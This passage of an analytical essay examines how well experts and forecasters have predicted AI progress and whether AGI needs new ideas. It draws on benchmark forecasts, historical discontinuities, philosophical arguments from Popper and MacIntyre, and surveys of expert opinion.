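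Other evidence links the change more directly to reasoning training. Every model that raised the best score after October 2024 in the *Rosetta Stone* data was a reasoning model. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning training, since developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models and the others would have improved faster with more attention. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested how well several kinds of curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines predicted them better than a single curve. That pattern looks more like a change of method than a gradual acceleration.

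Part of the acceleration may also come from the tests. Reasoning training works best on problems with answers that a program can check, and benchmarks contain many such problems. People also design new benchmarks around tasks that are hard but not impossible for the latest models. *General capability* gives this dependence on the tests as a reason for caution about the 2024 acceleration.

Reasoning training probably sped up progress, but without a dramatic jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 in September. At the earlier rate of about 0.35 a year, that gain would have taken a year instead of three months. This put o1-mini about nine months ahead of the trend, while AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

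Other technologies have changed pace in the same way. When cars began using jet engines, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles an hour to 164. Yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress when it compared each record with the overall trend. Although the jet engine was a new kind of machine, the first record set with one was only a little better than the last record set without it.

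### What a smooth curve can hide

Smooth progress is common in computing. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 review by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, and that the improvements tended to be incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve over several years. Unforeseen ideas could produce a curve like that, as a simple calculation shows.

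Suppose that efficiency triples in a typical year thanks to an average of 25 ideas, each of which raises it by about 4.5%, and that these ideas arrive at random and nobody can foresee any of them. The number of ideas in a given year will typically vary by the square root of 25, which is 5, so most years will bring between 20 and 30. Efficiency will then grow between 2.4-fold and 3.7-fold in most years. No existing study could distinguish those rates. On a graph covering a decade, the result would look like a steady trend because the random variation would average out, even though nobody foresaw any of the ideas.

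A few large ideas would be easier to see, but fast growth elsewhere can hide them too. The 2024 estimate for the transformer is a sevenfold saving in compute. If effective compute is growing fifteenfold a year, a saving of that size puts the field less than nine months ahead (log 7 / log 15 of a year). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, or about ten months of growth. Even their own figure for the transformer, a 352-fold gain, equals little more than two years. To put the field ten years ahead, a single idea would have to multiply efficiency by 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion. The lack of discontinuities in AI is therefore weak evidence against breakthroughs, because the field moves so fast that hardly any idea could show up as a discontinuity.

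A sudden jump in a measure of progress does not necessarily mean that somebody had a sudden insight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The intercontinental missile produced an even larger jump in 1957, equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace argues that somebody watching rockets could plausibly have predicted it, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean.

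Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show that a surprising discovery may have little effect on the trend. From 1957, physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected to work. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but the temperature was not far above the trend. The following year, researchers tried a similar ceramic and the record rose to over 90 degrees, a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

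## Whether researchers can foresee the next step

The ceramic superconductors of 1986 surprised almost everyone in the field. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some surprises of this kind are unavoidable, because foreseeing a new idea would mean already having it. Their arguments don't rule out many other kinds of forecast, so researchers may still be able to say something useful about a breakthrough path. People have tested some of these kinds by writing down forecasts about AI and scoring them later.

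### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course, as Marx thought he could predict the fall of capitalism. Popper had developed his main arguments by 1935, according to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but he thought then that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In 1957 he claimed to have refuted it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the refutation in five steps:

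1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food. Step 2 matters most for AI. Popper found it convincing in itself, because we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

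MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he took from Popper. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that within ten years someone will invent the wheel. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and realises that the wheel now exists as an idea. In premises, the argument runs:

1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
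2. If the invention depends on a radically new concept, saying what it is means working out that concept.
3. Working out the concept is the essential part of inventing it.
4. So nobody can predict such an invention before somebody has invented it.

Premise 1 is the weak one, because a person can predict that somebody will solve a problem without describing the solution. "Within ten years someone will find an easier way to move heavy loads" is a forecast that the companion could check, and it doesn't mention wheels. The same reply applies to Popper's step 2. Before the solar eclipse of May 1919, astronomers did not know whether the Sun would bend starlight by the amount Einstein had calculated, but they knew which question they would answer and roughly when. Scientists can even use an existing theory to predict a discovery in detail. In 1846 astronomers at the Berlin observatory found Neptune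 close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated an unseen planet must be.

MacIntyre also limited his argument to radically new concepts. He accepted that Jules Verne and the myth of Icarus had predicted human flight, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two concepts. By that standard, the argument may not apply to the transformer. A researcher in 2016 already had every concept needed to describe it, but lacked a reason to think that this combination of techniques would work better than others.

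Even the date of the wheel may have depended on tools as well as the idea. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* reports the archaeologist David Anthony's view that the difficulty of the carpentry probably delayed it until about 3500 BC. Wheels and axles have to fit closely, and the cast copper chisels needed to make them became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. A forecaster who knew this could have estimated the earliest date a wheel could be made, much as a forecaster today might ask what computers a new method would need.

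Popper accepted forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", which he thought typical of natural science. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can change when the conditions behind it change. Scaling laws are if-then forecasts, with the amount of compute as the condition. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final error accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Particular abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, rather than whether it had paid off. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, but GPT-4 did much better.

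The philosophical arguments therefore rule out describing a radically new idea before anyone has had it, but not estimating when somebody will solve a stated problem or how well the best system will perform next year. The way to find out whether people can make such estimates well is to check their record.

### Rutherford, Szilard and "fifty years"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in The Times. By his own later account, the speech annoyed him, and he thought of an answer while crossing a street. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, each of those could hit another atom, and the reactions would multiply. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain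 reaction.

People who think breakthroughs can come without warning often tell this story, because an expert's dismissal lasted about a day. But Szilard foresaw the kind of solution five years before it was found, without knowing which element would behave as he needed. He tested several without success and became so discouraged that on 21 December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that there was no longer any point in keeping it. Within days, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had reported the experiment that revealed uranium fission, and in January Szilard asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

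*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known version of the argument from such cases. Yudkowsky reports that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that if people that close to an invention could not see it coming, people further away have little chance. He compares Rutherford to AI researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels.

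The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky thinks that no event before AGI will do the same, because people will always be able to dispute what each new advance means.

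Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker than they look. He describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, but Rutherford's 1933 speech came five years before fission was discovered. Rutherford was talking about the methods of the time, which used far more energy than they released, and he was right about those. Wright made his remark, which he recalled in a 1908 speech, after a discouraging season of glider trials. Within months the brothers had built a wind tunnel, found that the published lift figures they relied on were unreliable, and started designing a much better glider. Fermi, as Szilard remembered the conversation, called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10% when asked what he meant. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this case alone can't show that his judgement was poor. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that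 nuclear energy was fifty years off, but admits he had lost the source.

The more serious objection is that these cases were chosen because the forecasts failed. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20, and this is still true just before the 1. Suppose an invention has the same small chance of arriving in every year and an average wait of *m* years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then

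P = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the average wait for an invention is fifty years, the chance that it arrives within two is about 4%. Someone who said "fifty years" about 25 such inventions, and was right about the average every time, should expect about one to arrive within two years. A historian looking for embarrassing forecasts would find that one, even though the estimate of the average was right.

The same search can also turn up predictions that were too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no fusion power station exists yet. Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, but he argues that they would have said it even if the advance had been near, because they meant only that they did not see how to do it. This fits the die analogy, in which the next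 roll looks the same however close the 1 is. It also fits his view that after the next breakthrough toward AGI, it will still be hard to guess how many more are needed.

But inventions don't always arrive at random. By the autumn of 1942 Fermi could measure how quickly neutrons multiplied in trial piles of uranium and graphite, and he knew roughly how large a pile he had to build. Yudkowsky agrees that Fermi was no longer surprised three months before the end. Being on the project mattered because progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts aren't among them. In a small example from AI, a participant in two forecasting contests wrote that he had declined to answer a question about a benchmark because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

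### Forecasts of test scores

A fairer test collects forecasts on many questions in advance and scores all of them. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. They gave probability distributions, and Hypermind, the platform that recruited them, paid them for accuracy. One benchmark, MATH, consists of mathematics contest problems that require a written answer. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them.

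*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH by 30 June 2022, and the actual best was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given scores that high a very low probability on both tests. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected. Progress was slower than predicted only on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

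The MATH result came out on 30 June, the date the forecasts were for, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the question had asked about 29 June. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some of the distributions could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without this limit, and they put only about a 25% chance on exceeding 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt's own expectations had been lower than those of the Hypermind forecasters, and he had found their prediction of just over 50% by 2025 surprisingly high.

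Part of the error came from methods that nobody had published when the forecasts closed in September 2021. Google's record-setting model, Minerva, wrote out its reasoning step by step and took the most common of many answers. Google researchers described step-by-step reasoning for large models in January 2022 and choosing the most common answer in March. The forecasters could have allowed for new methods without knowing what they would be. A reader pointed out that the best score on an earlier benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecaster who collected such cases would have expected occasional large jumps on a new test that few had attempted.

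Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following year and published his reasons. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023), he reports that MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th. He had also correctly named most of the sources of improvement, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, and had not considered that the next record might come from a system with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva.

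Other forecasters did worse with the same evidence. In July 2022 Steinhardt warned that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74.2%. A month later the forecasts were still too low, and the result lay far outside their range. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, superforecasters, who are chosen for their record on general questions, initially gave only a 5% chance that a model would pass 55% on MATH by 2024. AI experts did somewhat better, perhaps because some already knew about Minerva. Steinhardt's two questions are too few to show that he is a good forecaster, but they suggest that a year of practice and attention to how models are built can help.

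Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute then reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and the AI experts 8.6%. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

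Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* remarks that many papers call AI progress fast, but few people state how fast it has been or whether anyone expected it. Forecasters who make specific predictions can quickly learn whether they were wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's mid-January predictions, for METR's time horizon, already looked clearly too low by early March. Several years of rapid growth in time horizons were already visible in January, so a lack of past data doesn't explain the error.

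### Barriers that experts named

Researchers can predict a score more easily than they can say what reaching it will require. At a conference before he wrote his essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which a pronoun's meaning depends on common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

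The Winograd prediction seems to have been correct, but only narrowly. Scores were between 50% and 60% at the time of the panel, and within months a paper reported 70%. In 2019, soon after the two years were up, a language model scored about 90%. Yudkowsky took the panel's silence as a sign that it had no model of progress to support its talk of decades. The silence could also mean that the panelists were cautious about naming a specific feat in public, especially with the head of DeepMind in the room.

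Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on representing commonsense knowledge in computer programs (Long, 2019), gave more detailed answers in an August 2019 interview. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he said that researchers didn't know how to give computers basic common sense or how to represent the meaning of language and images, and that they had no good theory of learning. He saw these as barriers to human-level AI and did not think deep learning was aimed at them. He thought the field would need a major turnaround, and that even then the solutions would take decades. He would be surprised if AI matched people in all areas within fifty years.

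Long asked what a huge stride would look like. Davis said he would be impressed by a system that answered all the questions in a dataset designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. He would also be impressed by a program that could read a basic story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it.

A month later the Allen Institute for AI announced that its program Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of a school science exam for thirteen-year-olds. But Davis had asked for answers to questions so obvious to people that nobody would put them in an exam. The other feats came within about five years. Current LLMs routinely answer questions about stories they haven't seen, and in February 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 answering questions about a 44-minute silent film. Google chose the example, but several companies now sell models that accept video.

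These systems came from the deep learning that Davis thought was heading in the wrong direction. Either deep learning could acquire a good deal of common sense from text and pictures, or answering questions about a story requires less understanding than he assumed. Davis's 2023 survey of more than a hundred tests of common sense gives some support to the second explanation. He found that many of the tests were flawed and that they left important parts of common sense untested. But he named these feats before anyone had achieved them, which makes them a better test than a standard chosen afterwards. His forecast about human-level AI still has more than forty years to run, but his examples did not show how close the field was to doing the things that would impress him.

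Some researchers have built tests around abilities they thought existing methods would struggle to reach. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and he argued that making existing language models larger would not get far. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, when leading models solved only a few per cent of it. By December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved more than half.

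ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests AI systems on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. Only the lower score allows a fair comparison with other models. Both were measured on the same day, so the gap between them is not progress, but it shows how much a result can depend on ordinary software around the model.

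Similarly, in November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4. The best system scored about 5% on it in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems probably lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system would still have scored 58%.

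These results show that experts overestimated how long particular tests would last. It is less clear whether they were also wrong about what AI lacks. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and a model can do well on a test designed to reveal a weakness while still having that weakness elsewhere. Publishing a test also gives developers a target. The record partly fits the incremental picture, because researchers stated a problem clearly and others solved it soon afterwards. But those who stated the problem were often wrong about how different the solution would have to be from existing methods.

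It can be hard to tell whether AI has overcome a barrier. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When AI systems began proving dozens of obscure theorems, the author at first concluded that the prediction had failed, but after looking more closely found the result more ambiguous.

### Choosing between research ideas

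Researchers have to judge which idea to try next. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this judgment using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, that experiments had already compared. The task was to read descriptions of both ideas and say which had performed better.

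The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, who chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the same pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and given a tool for searching papers was right 64.4% of the time. On a larger set of 1,585 pairs from many areas of AI, it was right 77% of the time. Leading models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the search tool.

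The test with experts used only a few dozen pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample of research ideas, since researchers mostly write up methods that worked. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns in published papers but that its advantage there was modest. The experts saw only short descriptions, whereas researchers normally discuss an idea and run small trials before committing to it.

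Even so, the experts' result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the incremental picture. They knew the problems and could see the proposed solutions, but could not tell which would work. Jacobson and Nagle similarly disagreed about congestion, and only building and testing settled it. A field can still advance steadily if experiments are cheap and many people run them. Its progress then depends more on how many ideas researchers can try than on how well they choose among them. This fits what the anonymous researcher told Kaufman, that hardware determines how fast the field advances. But experiments on the largest models are so expensive that developers can try only a few ideas at full scale.

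### The grading of *AI 2027*

The most ambitious forecasts describe a whole course of events. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, presents a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and develop AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. In 2021, Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast for the years to 2026, which many readers later judged unusually accurate.

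In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the measures it could quantify had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would instead take about 37 months and happen in May 2028.

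The forecasters graded themselves, and had to judge whether loosely worded descriptions had come true. The 2025 predictions they graded were also the easiest part of the scenario, because they mostly extended trends that people could already see. The events of 2027 depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and a good score for the first year is weak evidence of whether that will happen.

A detailed story also becomes less likely with every event it includes. If a scenario contains ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. A scenario can still be useful, because readers can see which step failed and when. But its accuracy on the early steps shouldn't make the whole sequence seem probable.

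### Errors in both directions

Most of the graded forecasts since 2021 were too cautious, but AI researchers have a long history of being too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forecast of three to eight years attributed to Minsky dates from the same period, although he later insisted he was misquoted.

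More recent researchers have made this kind of error too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals use many deep learning programs in radiology, but they still employ radiologists and want to hire more.

Forecasters who were too optimistic mostly predicted that machines would take over a whole job or match people in general, while those who were too cautious mostly predicted test scores. This may partly explain why they erred in opposite directions. A benchmark defines the problem in advance, so developers know exactly what to improve, and a program can count the successes. A radiologist's work also includes talking to other doctors, handling unusual cases and taking responsibility for mistakes, which a forecaster who watches only the accuracy of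 image recognition will miss. Chess is an exception, since it is as well defined as any benchmark, but Simon and Newell were too optimistic about it because they underestimated how much computing power they would need.

Expert forecasts for the most general goals can also depend on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of an even chance within 44 years. For those asked the same about every occupation, the figure was 121 years, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yudkowsky thinks that people produce such numbers when they have no real estimate. A reader suggested instead that the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several individual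 jobs and then felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations. Either explanation suggests that the researchers didn't base their dates on a list of missing ideas.

Judging by the record, forecasts of well-defined scores a year or so ahead are reasonably reliable if the forecaster follows the methods closely and allows a wide margin for surprises. Experts can also identify what current systems do badly. They have been much less reliable at predicting how long a weakness will last or whether existing methods can remove it, and in the one direct test they could not choose the better of two research ideas. Nobody has yet shown that they can count the ideas still needed for AGI, because such a count can't be checked until AGI is built.

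## What experts believe is missing

The most quoted figure on whether AGI needs new ideas comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For a study of the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people and reported that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

### What the AAAI survey asked

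The question was about scaling, not about whether AGI needs a breakthrough. A researcher who expects AGI to come from ten more years of improvements to training methods, data and memory, all of kinds that specialists are already working on, should answer "unlikely", because those improvements aren't scaling. So should a researcher who thinks AGI needs five ideas that nobody has had. The 76% can therefore include people who expect either path.

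AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defines "current methods" as known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas". That definition would have separated incremental engineering from breakthroughs better than the wording of AAAI's study, carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The meaning of "scaling" was changing during those months. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and a respondent could have counted reasoning training as either a current approach or a new one.

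About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

AAAI's community includes many specialists in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. People who believe that will expect larger neural networks to fall short. They may see limits that deep learning specialists miss, or overrate the methods they know best. The study, written by 24 researchers, lists among its research challenges the question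 of whether reasoning at the level of AGI needs breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods.

News coverage made the result sound more definite. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a judgement on scaling LLMs, although AAAI had asked about all current approaches. The article also reported that some respondents thought progress was levelling off because GPT-5 had not yet appeared, but OpenAI released it that August.

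### Three groups of opinion

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, sorts expert opinion into three groups. It defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current designs to reach AGI by the early 2030s, with AI helping to do the research. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough. "Economic skeptics" mostly doubt that capable AI would change the economy quickly, so they could agree with either of the other groups about the technology.

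These groups don't match the incremental and breakthrough paths. Some paradigm shift advocates expect targeted improvements to existing designs, which could be ordinary engineering, while others expect a radical departure from them. Scaling maximalists allow for better algorithms but think compute matters much more. LLMs wrote most of the review's first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised, so the review is more useful as an overview of opinion than as evidence of any one person's views.

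Sarma and colleagues' most helpful distinction is between two questions about scaling: whether more compute and data will keep improving models, and whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence. A sceptic can answer yes to the first and no to the second. They think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, if the resulting models can be tested on problems unlike anything in their training data.

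The International AI Safety Report 2026, an intergovernmental review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a range of outcomes for 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The range covers nearly every possibility, which accurately reflects how divided experts are.

### Where eight prominent people stand

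| Person | What he thinks is missing | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Little that the present course won't supply | Heads Anthropic, which sells LLMs |
| Demis Hassabis | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs | Heads Google DeepMind, which builds LLMs and researches alternatives |
| Sam Altman | Better memory, and perhaps a new architecture | Heads OpenAI, which sells LLMs |
| Ilya Sutskever | A way for models to generalise as well as people do | Heads a start-up, Safe Superintelligence |
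| Yann LeCun | A few breakthroughs, especially in world models | Executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs |
| Rich Sutton | Learning from experience, without ever stopping | Has spent his career on reinforcement learning |
| François Chollet | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Co-founded a start-up, Ndea |
| Gary Marcus | Symbolic reasoning combined with neural networks | Has criticised deep learning publicly since 2012 |

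Amodei is the clearest advocate of the present course. At Davos in January 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted that within one or two years models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields. The next month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. According to that hypothesis, progress depends on the amount of compute, the quantity and range of the data, the length of training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement, and much less on particular clever techniques. Training models to reason fits this account as one more objective to scale, so Amodei's present course includes steps that other people call new ideas.

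Hassabis has said there is about an even chance that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs. In December 2025 he said that his company divided its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. He also said that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it.

Altman's position is less clear. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". That December he described "infinite, perfect memory" as the next big breakthrough, according to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025). In early 2026 he told students he would bet that there is another architecture to find, one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced.

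Altman made this remark when asked which underrated area of AI might suddenly take off. He added that models were now good enough to help find such an architecture, but he did not say that AGI depends on one. Marcus nonetheless treats the remark as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He also counts Hassabis among those who have given up on pure scaling, which poorly describes someone who gives even odds.

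In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach argues that Altman is probably right about the architecture, because mathematicians have proved that some of the transformer's worst properties are built into its design. One is the large amount of computation that attention needs on long texts. This is a good reason to look for a more efficient design, but it doesn't show that a transformer is incapable of AGI.

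In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he expected the field to return to an age of research, "just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He soon clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing progress, but that something important would still be missing. Asked how to fix the problem, he said he had opinions but that competition made it hard to discuss them, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has a solution.

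In a September 2025 interview, Sutton objected that LLMs learn what a person would say rather than what will actually happen, and that they have no goal that would make one action better than another. An animal, by contrast, tries something, sees the result and adjusts. He suspects that LLMs will become another example of his bitter lesson, because they rely on knowledge that people have written down, while a system that learns from experience can keep producing its own data. Reasoning training already answers part of his objection, since it gives a model a goal and rewards it for succeeding. But that training ends before anyone uses the model, and it mostly covers problems whose answers a program can check.

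Chollet has changed his view the most. He had argued that making language models larger would not help them much with unfamiliar puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his test in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough because it could adapt to tasks it had not seen. He thought o3 had added a search through possible lines of reasoning, which fitted his view that models needed something besides size.

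Marcus has long wanted systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. In 2025 he argued that models that write and run code had vindicated him, since code is symbolic. If he is right, developers supplied part of the missing architecture by connecting LLMs to existing software, without inventing a new kind of network.

The models released in 2026 have not persuaded the firmest critics. In September the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still did not consider LLMs a viable path to human-level intelligence. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported the same month that Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

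### Continual learning

One of four gaps that come up repeatedly in these arguments is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while in use. People do this all the time, but an LLM's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. Developers compensate by giving the model a long working text, called its context, and letting it save notes that a program can put back into the context later. They also periodically train a new version.

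Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's name, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The model also has to reread them each time. Altman's "perfect memory" would store everything a user had ever told the system, but it would probably have the same weakness with skills, since reading a complete diary of someone's piano lessons would not teach a person to play.

The obvious alternative is to keep adjusting the parameters. Researchers have known since the late 1980s why this is difficult. The same parameters store many things, so changing them to teach a network something new can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 *Nature* study by Sutton and colleagues, a network learned thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another. In one version of the experiment, its accuracy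 fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with a single adjustable layer. The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units.

Other proposed solutions limit which parameters change. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts by updating only the small set of memory entries most specific to those facts. The model's score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training of the whole network. This is promising, but the model was small and the facts were short. Having a large model learn a job over months would be a much harder test.

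Amodei doubts that the lack of continual learning matters much. He told Patel that a model with a long enough context might learn enough within it, and that lengthening the context was an engineering problem. If so, developers could reach AGI without solving continual learning.

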